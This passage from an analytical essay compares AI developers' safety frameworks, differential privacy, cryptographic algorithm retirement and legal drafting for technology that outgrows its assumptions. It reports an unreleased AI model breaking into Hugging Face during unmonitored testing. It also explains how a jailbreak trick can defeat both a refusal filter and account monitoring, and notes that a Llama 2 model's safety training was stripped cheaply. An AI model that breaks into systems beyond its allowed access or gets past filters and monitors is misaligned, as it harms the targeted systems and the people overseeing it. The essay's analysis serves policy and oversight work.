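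The Risk Reports improve on the older policy in one respect. Each covers every model publicly available at the time, so Anthropic has to reassess old models on a schedule, even if it hasn't changed them. The older policy also scheduled testing, but a report on overall risk can take into account new attack methods and safeguards that have stopped working.

The old policy also implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but the new policy does not. The remaining commitment to delay applies mainly to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model if the company clearly leads its competitors and lacks a strong safety argument, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

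Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. Two of the revisions concern the threshold for AI research, which shows how hard it is to define these capabilities precisely. Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after the company had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached it. The remaining threshold was a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

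In April Anthropic clarified that its threshold meant doubling the speed at which models improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it considered a case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress run out, so the overall speed stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because its concern is progress that keeps accelerating. But it would count a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

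Each of those revisions is defensible on its own, but it is hard for outsiders to hold a company to a threshold that it rewrites three times in five months while its models approach it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework failed more publicly. On 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework had no safeguards for this case, only an instruction to halt development until there were some.

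By then, OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra and begun to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. Another cause, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do.

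This was a simple infeasibility assumption. Nobody monitored the model because nobody thought it could carry out an attack that would need monitoring. Such assumptions are attractive because they save money, and the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation that OpenAI has to pay for.

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that rewards a model for success. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as organised, evidence-based arguments that a particular use or release of a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be hard, because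 each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

Some of this had become practice by 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before OpenAI's staff can use the model outside the research environment, and another before the public can. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. The company still uses capability thresholds, and its framework now covers what happens when a model reaches one. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology.

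Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combines thresholds with safety cases. It describes "critical capability levels" and sets lower alert thresholds that warn testers before a model reaches one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The framework's third version, from September 2025, requires a safety case review before the public launch of a model that reaches a critical level. It also requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, where mistakes could do harm before any launch. An early alert gives the company time to prepare, but it depends on the same kinds of test as the critical levels, so it too can become uninformative once every new model sets it off.

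### What safety cases rely on instead

In an inability argument, a company claims that its model can't help an attacker. In the arguments replacing it, the company accepts that the model might help, and tries to show that attackers won't get that help or that the company will stop them in time. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the claims a company could make about malicious users: that they can't get past the model's refusals, that monitors will catch them before they do serious harm, or that only trustworthy people have access.

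Suppose an attacker needs 20 pieces of advice, and a filter blocks 95% of requests for them. The attacker can keep rephrasing, so getting all 20 takes 400 requests on average. The filter alone only delays the attacker, but the 380 blocked requests give the company many chances to close the account. If someone finds a trick that gets 90% of requests through, the attacker needs only about 22 requests, of which about two are blocked. A single trick can therefore defeat both the filter and the monitoring, and a good safety case has to consider that.

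Safety cases also assume that something is infeasible. The assumption is now about what attackers can do to the model's safeguards instead of what the model can do, and it can stop being true just as suddenly. Anthropic concedes that it can't give guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

The newer assumption is nevertheless easier to check. A company that runs the model can see blocked requests, pay outsiders to look for ways around the filter, and repair it the next day. None of this works for open-weight models, so nearly the only argument available for them is still that they lack the capability, and that has to remain true for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

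Safety cases also still use the argument that a model is unable to cause a particular harm. Anthropic expects that a case about sabotage by AI systems can at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", then add more evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. That seems right for weak models, as long as somebody decides in advance what would end this heavy reliance on capability limitations.

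Judging a safety case takes more expertise than comparing a score with a threshold, and so far the companies mostly judge their own. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI "nascent". Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, although the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can also request a review. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

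### Learning from experience or loosening commitments

Anthropic says version 3.0 is the result of two and a half years of experience. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it partly by arguing that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause. Without the threat of a pause, in his view, Anthropic can admit more freely that a model is dangerous.

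Others saw Anthropic withdrawing a promise when it became hard to keep. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company because they had understood the pause as binding and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. The old policy did have an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections.

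Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative at first but later became more positive. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would not keep, and they value the Risk Reports. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still assesses its own work.

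The evidence supports the first reading for Anthropic's model assessments. Its tests had stopped separating dangerous models from harmless ones, and adding more tests of the same kind would not have helped. But the evidence doesn't support dropping the pause. Anthropic faced the same ambiguity in May 2025 and responded by adding safeguards. By 2026, the next set of safeguards cost far more and competitors were close behind. These may be good reasons to give up the promise to pause, but they concern competition and have little to do with whether anyone can measure a model's abilities.

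OpenAI's changes look more like learning, since they followed an incident and placed new burdens on the company. But OpenAI specified safeguards for Critical models only once it had one it wanted to release, which is a bad time to decide how much protection is enough.

### What the state laws require

California and New York require frameworks of this kind from large developers whose models exceed the compute thresholds set by state law. Neither law specifies which abilities are too dangerous or how to test for them. Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds and must publish them.

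California can fine a company that doesn't follow its own published framework. This makes the company's promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Some now keep a separate framework for legal compliance. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets the California and EU requirements, while its Preparedness Framework contains practices that go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework.

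Developers in California must review their frameworks at least once a year, so a threshold is less likely to go out of date unnoticed. But the review doesn't have to make the framework stricter. A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can raise it if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days, and this law gives the state no power to restore the old threshold.

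## How differential privacy and cryptography plan for stronger attackers

A company's test of a model, like a hospital's test of a dataset, shows what someone could do on the day of the test. Statisticians and cryptographers have worked for longer on protecting information from attackers who will keep improving. Some statisticians now publish results using differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from one person's data, however skilled the attacker is. Cryptographers can seldom prove a guarantee that strong, so they estimate how much work an attack would take and try to replace each method before that attack becomes feasible.

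### A survey answered with coin tosses

The statisticians' method is easiest to see in randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. In a common version, each person tosses a coin out of the researcher's sight. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is.

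Someone who has taken drugs says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. If the true share of drug takers is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is

1/4 + p/2.

If 350 of the 1,000 say yes, the researcher can estimate that *p* is 20%.

Suppose Ruth Hale's neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that Hale has taken drugs, and then learns that she answered yes. A drug taker is three times as likely to give that answer as someone who has not taken drugs, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and the neighbour's estimate from 10% to 25%. No answer can change the odds by more than a factor of three.

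### The definition

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined in 2006, extends this limit to any kind of publication. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, give the usual inequality:

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, *A* is the procedure that turns a dataset into a publishable result, and *S* is a set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair and every *S*. The procedure must therefore involve chance, like the coin tosses, and no result may be much more likely with a person's data than without it.

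The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result. In the survey the largest factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. δ (delta) allows a tiny probability that this limit fails, and is zero in the survey. The table shows what different values of ε permit when δ is zero.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 1% suspicion can rise, because of the person's own data, to at most |
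|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

An organisation that already holds the true data can add the randomness itself before publishing a count. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, so the noise can have a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, which is about 14 when ε is 0.1. Noise of that size hardly matters for a city with 12,000 diabetics, but it makes the figure for a village with six of them useless.

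### Why better attackers don't weaken the guarantee

Outside information changes what an attacker believes beforehand, but not the factor by which an answer multiplies the odds. If the neighbour has seen a suggestive photograph and already thinks there is a 60% chance that Hale has taken drugs, Hale's yes raises this to 82%, which again triples the odds. The neighbour is now more confident mainly because of the photograph, which would have been just as revealing if Hale had never taken part in the survey.

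Later computation doesn't help the attacker either. Let *f* be anything an attacker might do with the published result, such as feeding it to a language model. With δ at zero,

P[f(A(D)) ∈ T] = P[A(D) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ f⁻¹(T)] = e^ε × P[f(A(D′)) ∈ T],

where *T* is any set of conclusions and f⁻¹(T) is the set of published results that lead to them. The proof puts no limit on how clever *f* is or how long it runs, so it already covers the models of 2040. The first section's *c(t)*, the cost of an attack at a given time, doesn't appear in it.

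Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what the data holder publishes, so it does not protect people if a thief copies their original records from the server. The guarantee can also fail if programmers implement it badly. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that ordinary rounding in computer arithmetic could reveal the true value behind the noise.

The noise itself usually depends on an infeasibility assumption. Computers rarely have enough true randomness, so they use a formula to stretch a small amount of it. Two Census Bureau researchers, Simson Garfinkel and Philip Leclerc, estimated in 2020 that protecting that year's census would take about 90 terabytes of random data, which they planned to generate with the cipher AES. Anyone who could predict the generator's output could subtract the noise. Assuming that nobody can predict it is far safer than assuming that nobody will compare a hospital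 file with a voter list.

### How repeated releases add up

A data holder can weaken the protection by publishing more. If the researcher asks Hale the same question ten times, with new coin tosses each time, she will say yes about seven or eight times if she has taken drugs and two or three times if she hasn't. Each answer can triple the odds, so ten answers can multiply them by up to 3^10, or 59,049.

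The values of ε generally add up across releases, so a holder sets a total, called a privacy budget, and divides it among everything it plans to publish. With a budget of 1, it can publish one count with noise of about 1.4, or ten counts with noise of about 14 each. If the holder accepts a small δ, more careful accounting gives a total loss that grows more slowly over many releases than the simple sum. Once the budget is used up, the holder has to stop publishing or accept a weaker guarantee.

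In practice, nobody tracks the total ε across organisations. If two hospitals treat the same patient and each publishes statistics with an ε of 1, the patient's combined ε is 2. Similarly, if five relatives with similar genes are all in a dataset, the limit on what it reveals about the family as a whole is 5ε.

### The European test with and without one record

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation include a similar comparison. Under the No Inference criterion, a holder has to know whether an inference about a person came from that person's record. This may be impossible to trace, for example because a machine-learning system made the inference. Paragraph 71 therefore lets the holder produce two versions of the anonymised data, one without the person's record, and try the inference on both. If the inference works only on the version that includes the record, it relied on the record.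 Footnote 43 calls the two versions A(D) and A(D′), much as in the definition of differential privacy.

In one of the draft's examples, a company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who form one team, together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The inference depends on the sixth engineer's record, because without it the published total would be €480,000 and the same subtraction would give zero.

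By contrast, the bank in the earlier example turns down a loan applicant because of patterns in old records. It would pass this test even if those records included the applicant's own, as long as the same patterns appear without it. Differential privacy also allows such conclusions.

The EDPB's test covers much less than differential privacy. It checks one inference about one person, using a method the holder knows. If someone invents a better method in 2030, the holder has to run the test again, and by then it may have deleted the original data. In that case, the draft's fallback is to check whether general knowledge could have led to the same conclusion. A proof of differential privacy covers every person and every inference, and it stays valid after the holder deletes the originals. The EDPB's test is still useful because it also works on data published without noise, as most data are.

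### What the noise costs

The engineers' company could publish its total with differential privacy, but the total would be nearly useless. If salaries can be as high as €100,000 and ε is 1, the noise is typically about €141,000. Privacy protection also makes the drug survey less precise. Its estimate of 20% has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had told the truth. To make up for this, the researcher would have to ask 5.7 times as many people.

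The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the 2020 census after its test attack on the 2010 tables. It published exact state populations but added noise to most counts within states. States use those counts to draw electoral districts of equal population, and Alabama sued over the noise in March 2021. A federal court refused to block the method that June, and the state later dropped the case.

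In 2021, Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that a trial version of the data made it impossible to draw districts of strictly equal population and tended to undercount racially mixed precincts. The bureau then raised ε from 12.2 to 19.61 for the final redistricting data, which made them more accurate. In areas with at least 500 people, it aimed to keep the largest racial group's share within five percentage points of the counted figure at least 95% of the time. Data for single blocks were still unreliable. They showed some blocks with residents but no occupied homes, and the bureau advised people to combine blocks before using them.

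With the larger ε, the guarantee is very weak. The tables about people account for 17.14 of the 19.61, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 28 million. The guarantee would therefore allow someone who suspected a fact about a person at odds of one in a million to end up 97% sure of it. The bureau's best defence is that this is a worst case. It spread the budget over many tables, from the whole nation down to single blocks, so an attacker learns much less from any one of them. That is probably right, but the evidence comes from testing known attacks and can go out of date.

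The critics in the census dispute showed that the noise harmed uses that the law requires, but the method's defenders had good reason to distrust the older protections. In December 2022 the bureau said that the science didn't yet exist to fully apply formal privacy to the American Community Survey, which asks many more questions of far fewer people than the census does.

Companies can also advertise differential privacy while permitting a large loss of privacy. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined the software that Apple's computers used to report on their users. Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total ε of up to 16 and reset that budget every day. Apple disputed the analysis. A promise of differential privacy means little unless the company also publishes ε, what counts as one person's data, and the period that the budget covers.

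### Synthetic data with and without a guarantee

Many companies now offer *synthetic data* as a replacement for anonymised data. They train a generative model on real records and use it to produce invented records with similar patterns. The invented records are not meant to describe real people, but the model can memorise unusual real records and reproduce them almost exactly.

Ganev and De Cristofaro compare two approaches to privacy in synthetic data. One trains the model with differential privacy, and the other measures how close the synthetic records are to the real ones. They describe three common measures: the share of exact copies, the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, and the ratio of that distance to the distance to the second nearest. A dataset passes if its synthetic records are no closer to the training data than a separate sample of real records is.

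Vendors often compare only the fifth percentile of the two distance measures. Suppose 200 of 10,000 invented records are near-copies of real patients' records, each with one digit changed. The dataset can still pass all three tests, because none of the 200 is an exact copy and together they make up only 2% of the file. Patients with rare diseases are the most likely to be copied this way, because models most easily memorise records that resemble no others.

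The scores can also leak information, because a vendor computes them from the real data and shows them to the client, without any privacy protection, each time it generates a new dataset. Yet about half of the leading vendors rely only on such scores, and the European Commission used them to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

A differentially private model avoids both problems. The client can generate any number of records without using more of the privacy budget, because the records are computed from the trained model without using the real data again. Training the model further on real data does use more of the budget. Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that differential privacy can meet Europe's anonymity standard in appropriate contexts and that similarity scores probably can't. Ganev works at SAS, which sells synthetic data software, but the argument follows from the definitions.

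These methods don't eliminate the loss of accuracy. Theresa Stadler and colleagues found in 2022 that synthetic data either failed to protect unusual people or lost much of its usefulness, and that it was hard to predict which would happen. A model on which rare patients have almost no influence protects them well but is of little use for studying rare diseases.

### Does AI safety have a comparable guarantee?

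Differential privacy can limit what a language model memorises. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. It performed about as well as models trained without it five years earlier. The guarantee covers passages rather than people, so it is much weaker for someone mentioned in hundreds of passages.

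The same limit explains why differentially private training can't stop a model from helping with weapons. Such training restricts what the model learns from any single passage, but dangerous knowledge is usually spread over many textbooks and papers. Preventing the model from learning what many documents agree on would make it useless.

Image recognition programs can be given a mathematical guarantee against attackers, but it is narrow. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had a program classify many noisy copies of a picture and take a majority vote. They could then prove, with a tiny chance of error, that no attacker could change the answer by altering the picture less than a certain amount. The program was right and provably stable for 49% of a standard collection of photographs. But this result covered only tiny changes, equivalent to shifting one colour value of one pixel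 by up to half its range. It doesn't protect against an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

Programmers can also prove that software keeps one program from reading or changing another's memory, which could help contain an AI system. Such a proof doesn't cover what a person does with the system's advice. To prove that the system won't give any future attacker serious help with a weapon, someone would first have to define "serious help with a weapon" as precisely as the set *S* in the inequality above, and nobody has. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024 that developers prove an AI system safe within a mathematical model of the world. The proof would be only as good as that model, and no such model exists for biology or human persuasion. The capability tests, refusals and filters that AI companies rely on today provide no such guarantee.

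### Measuring an attack in bits

Nearly all encryption lacks one too. The exception is the one-time pad, which needs a random key as long as the message and is too cumbersome for most purposes. Ordinary ciphers use short keys, so an attacker with enough time could try every possible key.

A cryptographic method has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, had 56-bit keys, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could find a key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and found one in 56 hours. NIST, the US standards institute, had already begun looking for a successor, but it didn't withdraw DES until 2005.

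AES, the successor to DES, has keys of at least 128 bits, 72 more than DES. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so the 1998 machine would need about 10^20 years to try every key. In the first section's model, each extra bit offsets one halving of the attack's cost. If that cost halves every two years, the margin from the 72 extra bits lasts 144 years, and the longer keys make the cipher only slightly slower. A hospital can't add a similar margin to its records, because the changes needed to make them harder to match would make them useless long before matching became 2^72 times harder.

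Cryptographers also get early warnings. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. The best attacks that are faster than trying every key break seven rounds. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the safety margin of an anonymised dataset.

### Retiring a method before it fails

Those calculations assume steady progress, but a new mathematical idea can remove many bits of security at once. The hash function SHA-1 turns any file into a 160-bit fingerprint, which software uses to check that a file or signature is genuine. Creating two files with the same fingerprint must therefore be infeasible. Trying files at random takes about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu found a method that took about 2^69, some 2,000 times fewer.

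In 2005, even the best known attack on SHA-1 required too much computation to carry out, but NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2013 at the latest. Researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced the first two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. NIST has set 31 December 2030 as the end date for the remaining uses, so retiring SHA-1 will have taken 25 years.

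A retirement date for a cryptographic algorithm protects only those who stop using the algorithm by then. Researchers had broken MD5, an older hash function, by 2004, but Microsoft still accepted it in one part of its systems in 2012. The spy program Flame used a forged MD5 certificate to pose as a Windows update.

The largest retirement so far is in public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line (key establishment) and people sign documents digitally. Most of it uses RSA or elliptic curves. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both. No such machine is known to exist yet, but NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024.

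NIST proposed its timetable in November 2024. In a slide presentation, Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, summarises it as discouraging the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. A copy of the text from NAESB, an energy standards body, shows that the first date applies to signatures with 112 bits of security, while those with 128 bits or more have only the second. NIST had previously planned to forbid the 112-bit methods from the start of 2031, but relaxed that date because organisations would be moving to the new algorithms at the same time. In the summer of 2026, NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the timetable as a draft.

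The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets firmer deadlines for federal agencies. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that a later memo sets dates for the systems the order leaves out. The National Security Agency (NSA) has its own rules for military and intelligence systems.

| Who set the date | What has to happen | When |
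|---|---|---|
| NSA | new national security systems use quantum-resistant algorithms | from 1 January 2027 |
| White House order | the most important civilian federal systems switch key establishment | by 31 December 2030 |
| White House order | the same systems switch digital signatures | by 31 December 2031 |
| White House memo | remaining federal systems switch | by 2035 |
| NIST draft | nobody subject to NIST's standards uses the vulnerable methods | after 2035 |

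Key establishment comes first because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. Signatures are less urgent because an attacker can't forge them until they have that computer. Ordinary ciphers such as AES-128 stay on the approved list because quantum computers are much less useful for breaking them.

### When the attack comes from another direction

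All these dates were based on the assumption that the danger was quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster because AI companies had informed the government of discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

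The two companies have said that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, but not which methods are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Officials said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

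The retirement plan helped even though it was based on the wrong threat, because replacements already existed. The companies say the newly found weaknesses don't affect these replacements. But the plan's dates came from forecasts about quantum hardware, so they may be years too late for an attack that doesn't need a quantum computer.

The replacement algorithms aren't certain to last either. The White House memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes them only as "believed to be sufficiently secure". In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the algorithms are relatively new. One candidate, SIKE, had survived years of NIST's review before two researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

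In the same week as the NSA's advice, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the method is no practical threat, but that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run. Some alarms are false, such as the supposed quantum attack on the same kind of mathematics described in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Three researchers had refuted the attack by mid-August. Because of cases like these, the NSA now stresses being able to replace an algorithm quickly as much as choosing a strong one.

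### The hypothesis that failed in October

A more basic assumption had failed a few weeks earlier. Many problems in computer science can be written as 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Better methods exist, but for about 25 years most experts accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that there is some constant *c* greater than zero for which every method needs at least about

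2^(cn)

steps on the hardest puzzles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, with a computer-checked proof. There is a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

The puzzles are still hard. If the number of steps were 2^(n/log₂ n), for example, a puzzle with 1,000 variables would take about 2^100 steps instead of 2^1,000, which is far fewer but still too many to be practical. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

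The encryption now in use doesn't depend on the hypothesis. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and mathematicians have known for decades how to factor them in less than exponential time. This is why an RSA key needs 3,072 bits to give 128 bits of security. The search for an AES key can be written as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle has thousands of variables, and a result about ever larger puzzles doesn't necessarily save any work at one fixed size. In theory, the refutation does rule out fully exponential security for very simple ciphers, those that need only a fixed number of operations for each bit of the key.

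It matters more as evidence about expert judgement. Computer scientists trusted the hypothesis because many clever people had failed to disprove it, and cryptographers trust RSA and AES for much the same reason. But AI may now search for attacks faster and more widely than people have. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* describes this worry among leading cryptographers after OpenAI released several hundred other mathematical results earlier in October.

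### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple way to decide when to start replacing a method. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to migrate to a new method, and *z* the number of years until the attack works. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital's messages must stay secret for 25 years, migrating to a new encryption method takes seven, and a working attack is 15 years away. Messages sent with the old method in year 7 should stay secret until year 32, but anyone who recorded them can read them from year 15. Migrating at once would protect all future messages but not those already recorded, because the 25 years of required secrecy is longer than the 15 years until the attack.

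The legal status of recorded messages can also change. Under the EDPB's draft, a company that holds encrypted data without the key must consider whether it could break the encryption by means reasonably likely to be used. If breaking it becomes affordable, data that were anonymous for that company may become personal data.

### Things that nobody can recall

Published datasets are in an even worse position under Mosca's inequality. Suppose a university publishes health records that will be sensitive for 50 years. It can't migrate the copies that other people hold, no matter how large *y* is. The release is therefore safe only if *z* is greater than *x*, meaning that a worthwhile attack is more than 50 years away.

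Under the cost model from the first section, if success is worth $20 to an attacker and the cost of an attack halves every year, the attack would have to cost about $22 quadrillion at the time of release to stay unprofitable for 50 years. That is roughly 200 times what the world produces in a year. If the cost halves every five years, about $20,500 is enough. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on a forecast of progress over those 50 years, which nobody can make with much confidence.

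It may be more honest to work with probabilities. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone finds a practical attack, the chance that it happens within 50 years is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

To keep this below 5%, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.1%. Publishing a count with differential privacy and a small ε doesn't require such a forecast, but the method can't preserve detailed individual records.

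For an open-weight model, *x* is how long a dangerous ability would stay dangerous, and *z* is how long outsiders need to draw that ability out of the published weights. If the model already has the ability and the developer relies on its refusals, *z* is close to zero, since researchers removed the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200. If the model lacks the ability, *z* depends on future training methods and tools. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous before its release was evidence that *z* was more than zero in August 2025, but it couldn't show by how much.

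The danger from releasing a model, unlike the harm from releasing a patient's diagnosis, can sometimes be reduced afterwards. Suppose outsiders need three years to turn a published model into a tool that breaks into a common type of hospital software. If hospitals need five years to replace that software, they will be exposed for two years. If they can replace it in two years, the release is safe in this respect, so paying for faster replacement is an alternative to withholding the model. Defences against biological weapons arrive more slowly and could take decades.

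The release of better open-weight models also shortens *x*, because an older model then provides no uplift. But a developer that counts on this assumes that someone else will release a model at least as dangerous.

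## Ways to write rules that stay valid, and what each costs

NIST can set a retirement date for a cipher because a stronger one is ready to replace it. Legislators who exempt anonymised data or smaller AI models seldom have a replacement rule ready, so they have to decide in advance who will check whether the exemption still makes sense and what happens if it doesn't.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives a nineteenth-century example of a law that became obsolete because its premise failed. Some American states wanted to keep land open for grazing, so they let farmers claim for damage by stray cattle only if the farm was properly fenced. This worked because fencing a large farm cost too much. Barbed wire then made fencing cheap, and the statutes no longer kept the land open.

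### Why better wording isn't enough

Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show the limits of "technology-neutral" laws, which many people want because they don't favour any particular technology. A law that requires anti-lock brakes excludes better brakes that work differently. A law that instead requires every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road is fair to all existing brakes, but it would exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A duty to "act so as to preserve human life" would cover every possible invention but give car makers almost no guidance.

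Privacy law involves the same choice. HIPAA's list of identifiers to delete prescribes a method, like a rule requiring anti-lock brakes, while the GDPR's test prescribes a result, like a rule setting a maximum stopping distance. A general duty not to harm patients would never go out of date, but a records clerk couldn't apply it.

Bennett Moses advises legislators to write at the most general level that still tells people what to do, and to let an agency set and update the details. Agencies can change a rule faster than a legislature can, though she concedes that they don't always have the power or the will. American agencies lost some of that power in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, on which she had partly relied. Under that doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A legislature that wants an agency to be able to change a threshold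 should now say so in the statute.

Her most useful suggestion for keeping rules from weakening unnoticed is a checklist for law reform bodies. For each rule, reviewers ask whether it achieves its purpose partly because something doesn't exist yet. For HIPAA in 2000, that would have included a machine that can read a patient's notes and search the web for a match. Drafters can also write the assumption into the rule, so that anyone can later check whether it is still true.

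*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents the opposite view, that rules for particular technologies are brittle and that the general tools of judge-made common law are already powerful enough. The export limits that came to cover desktop computers support the point about brittleness. But the common law mostly works after somebody sues over a harm, and a patient whose record someone has secretly matched doesn't know whom to sue.

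### Eight methods compared

| Method | What sets off a review | Who must act | Things already released | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard, such as "state of the art" | a dispute or inspection | the holder, then a regulator or court | covered while someone uses them | low |
| Threshold indexed to the frontier or to efficiency | new data | whoever calculates the index | may gain or lose duties each year | fairly high if the formula is public |
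| Baseline with a fixed date | each new test | the developer | nobody has to retest them | high, but the test gets harder to run |
| Label that expires | the calendar | the holder | lose the label unless the holder renews it | high |
| Revision by a regulator | a timetable or the regulator's own decision | the regulator | depends on the transitional rules | high between revisions |
| Number plus power to designate exceptions | a warning or suspicion | the regulator | the regulator can add them later | high for most, low near the line |
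| Duties after release | an incident or a new attack | the holder or developer | covered as long as somebody controls them | medium |
| Rule on conduct that ignores the label | a harmful act | police, a regulator or the victim | covered | high for honest users |

Legal scholars usually discuss predictability as a choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice depends largely on how often people will use the law. A rule takes more effort to write because somebody has to work out the answer beforehand, while a standard takes more effort to apply because each user has to work it out again.

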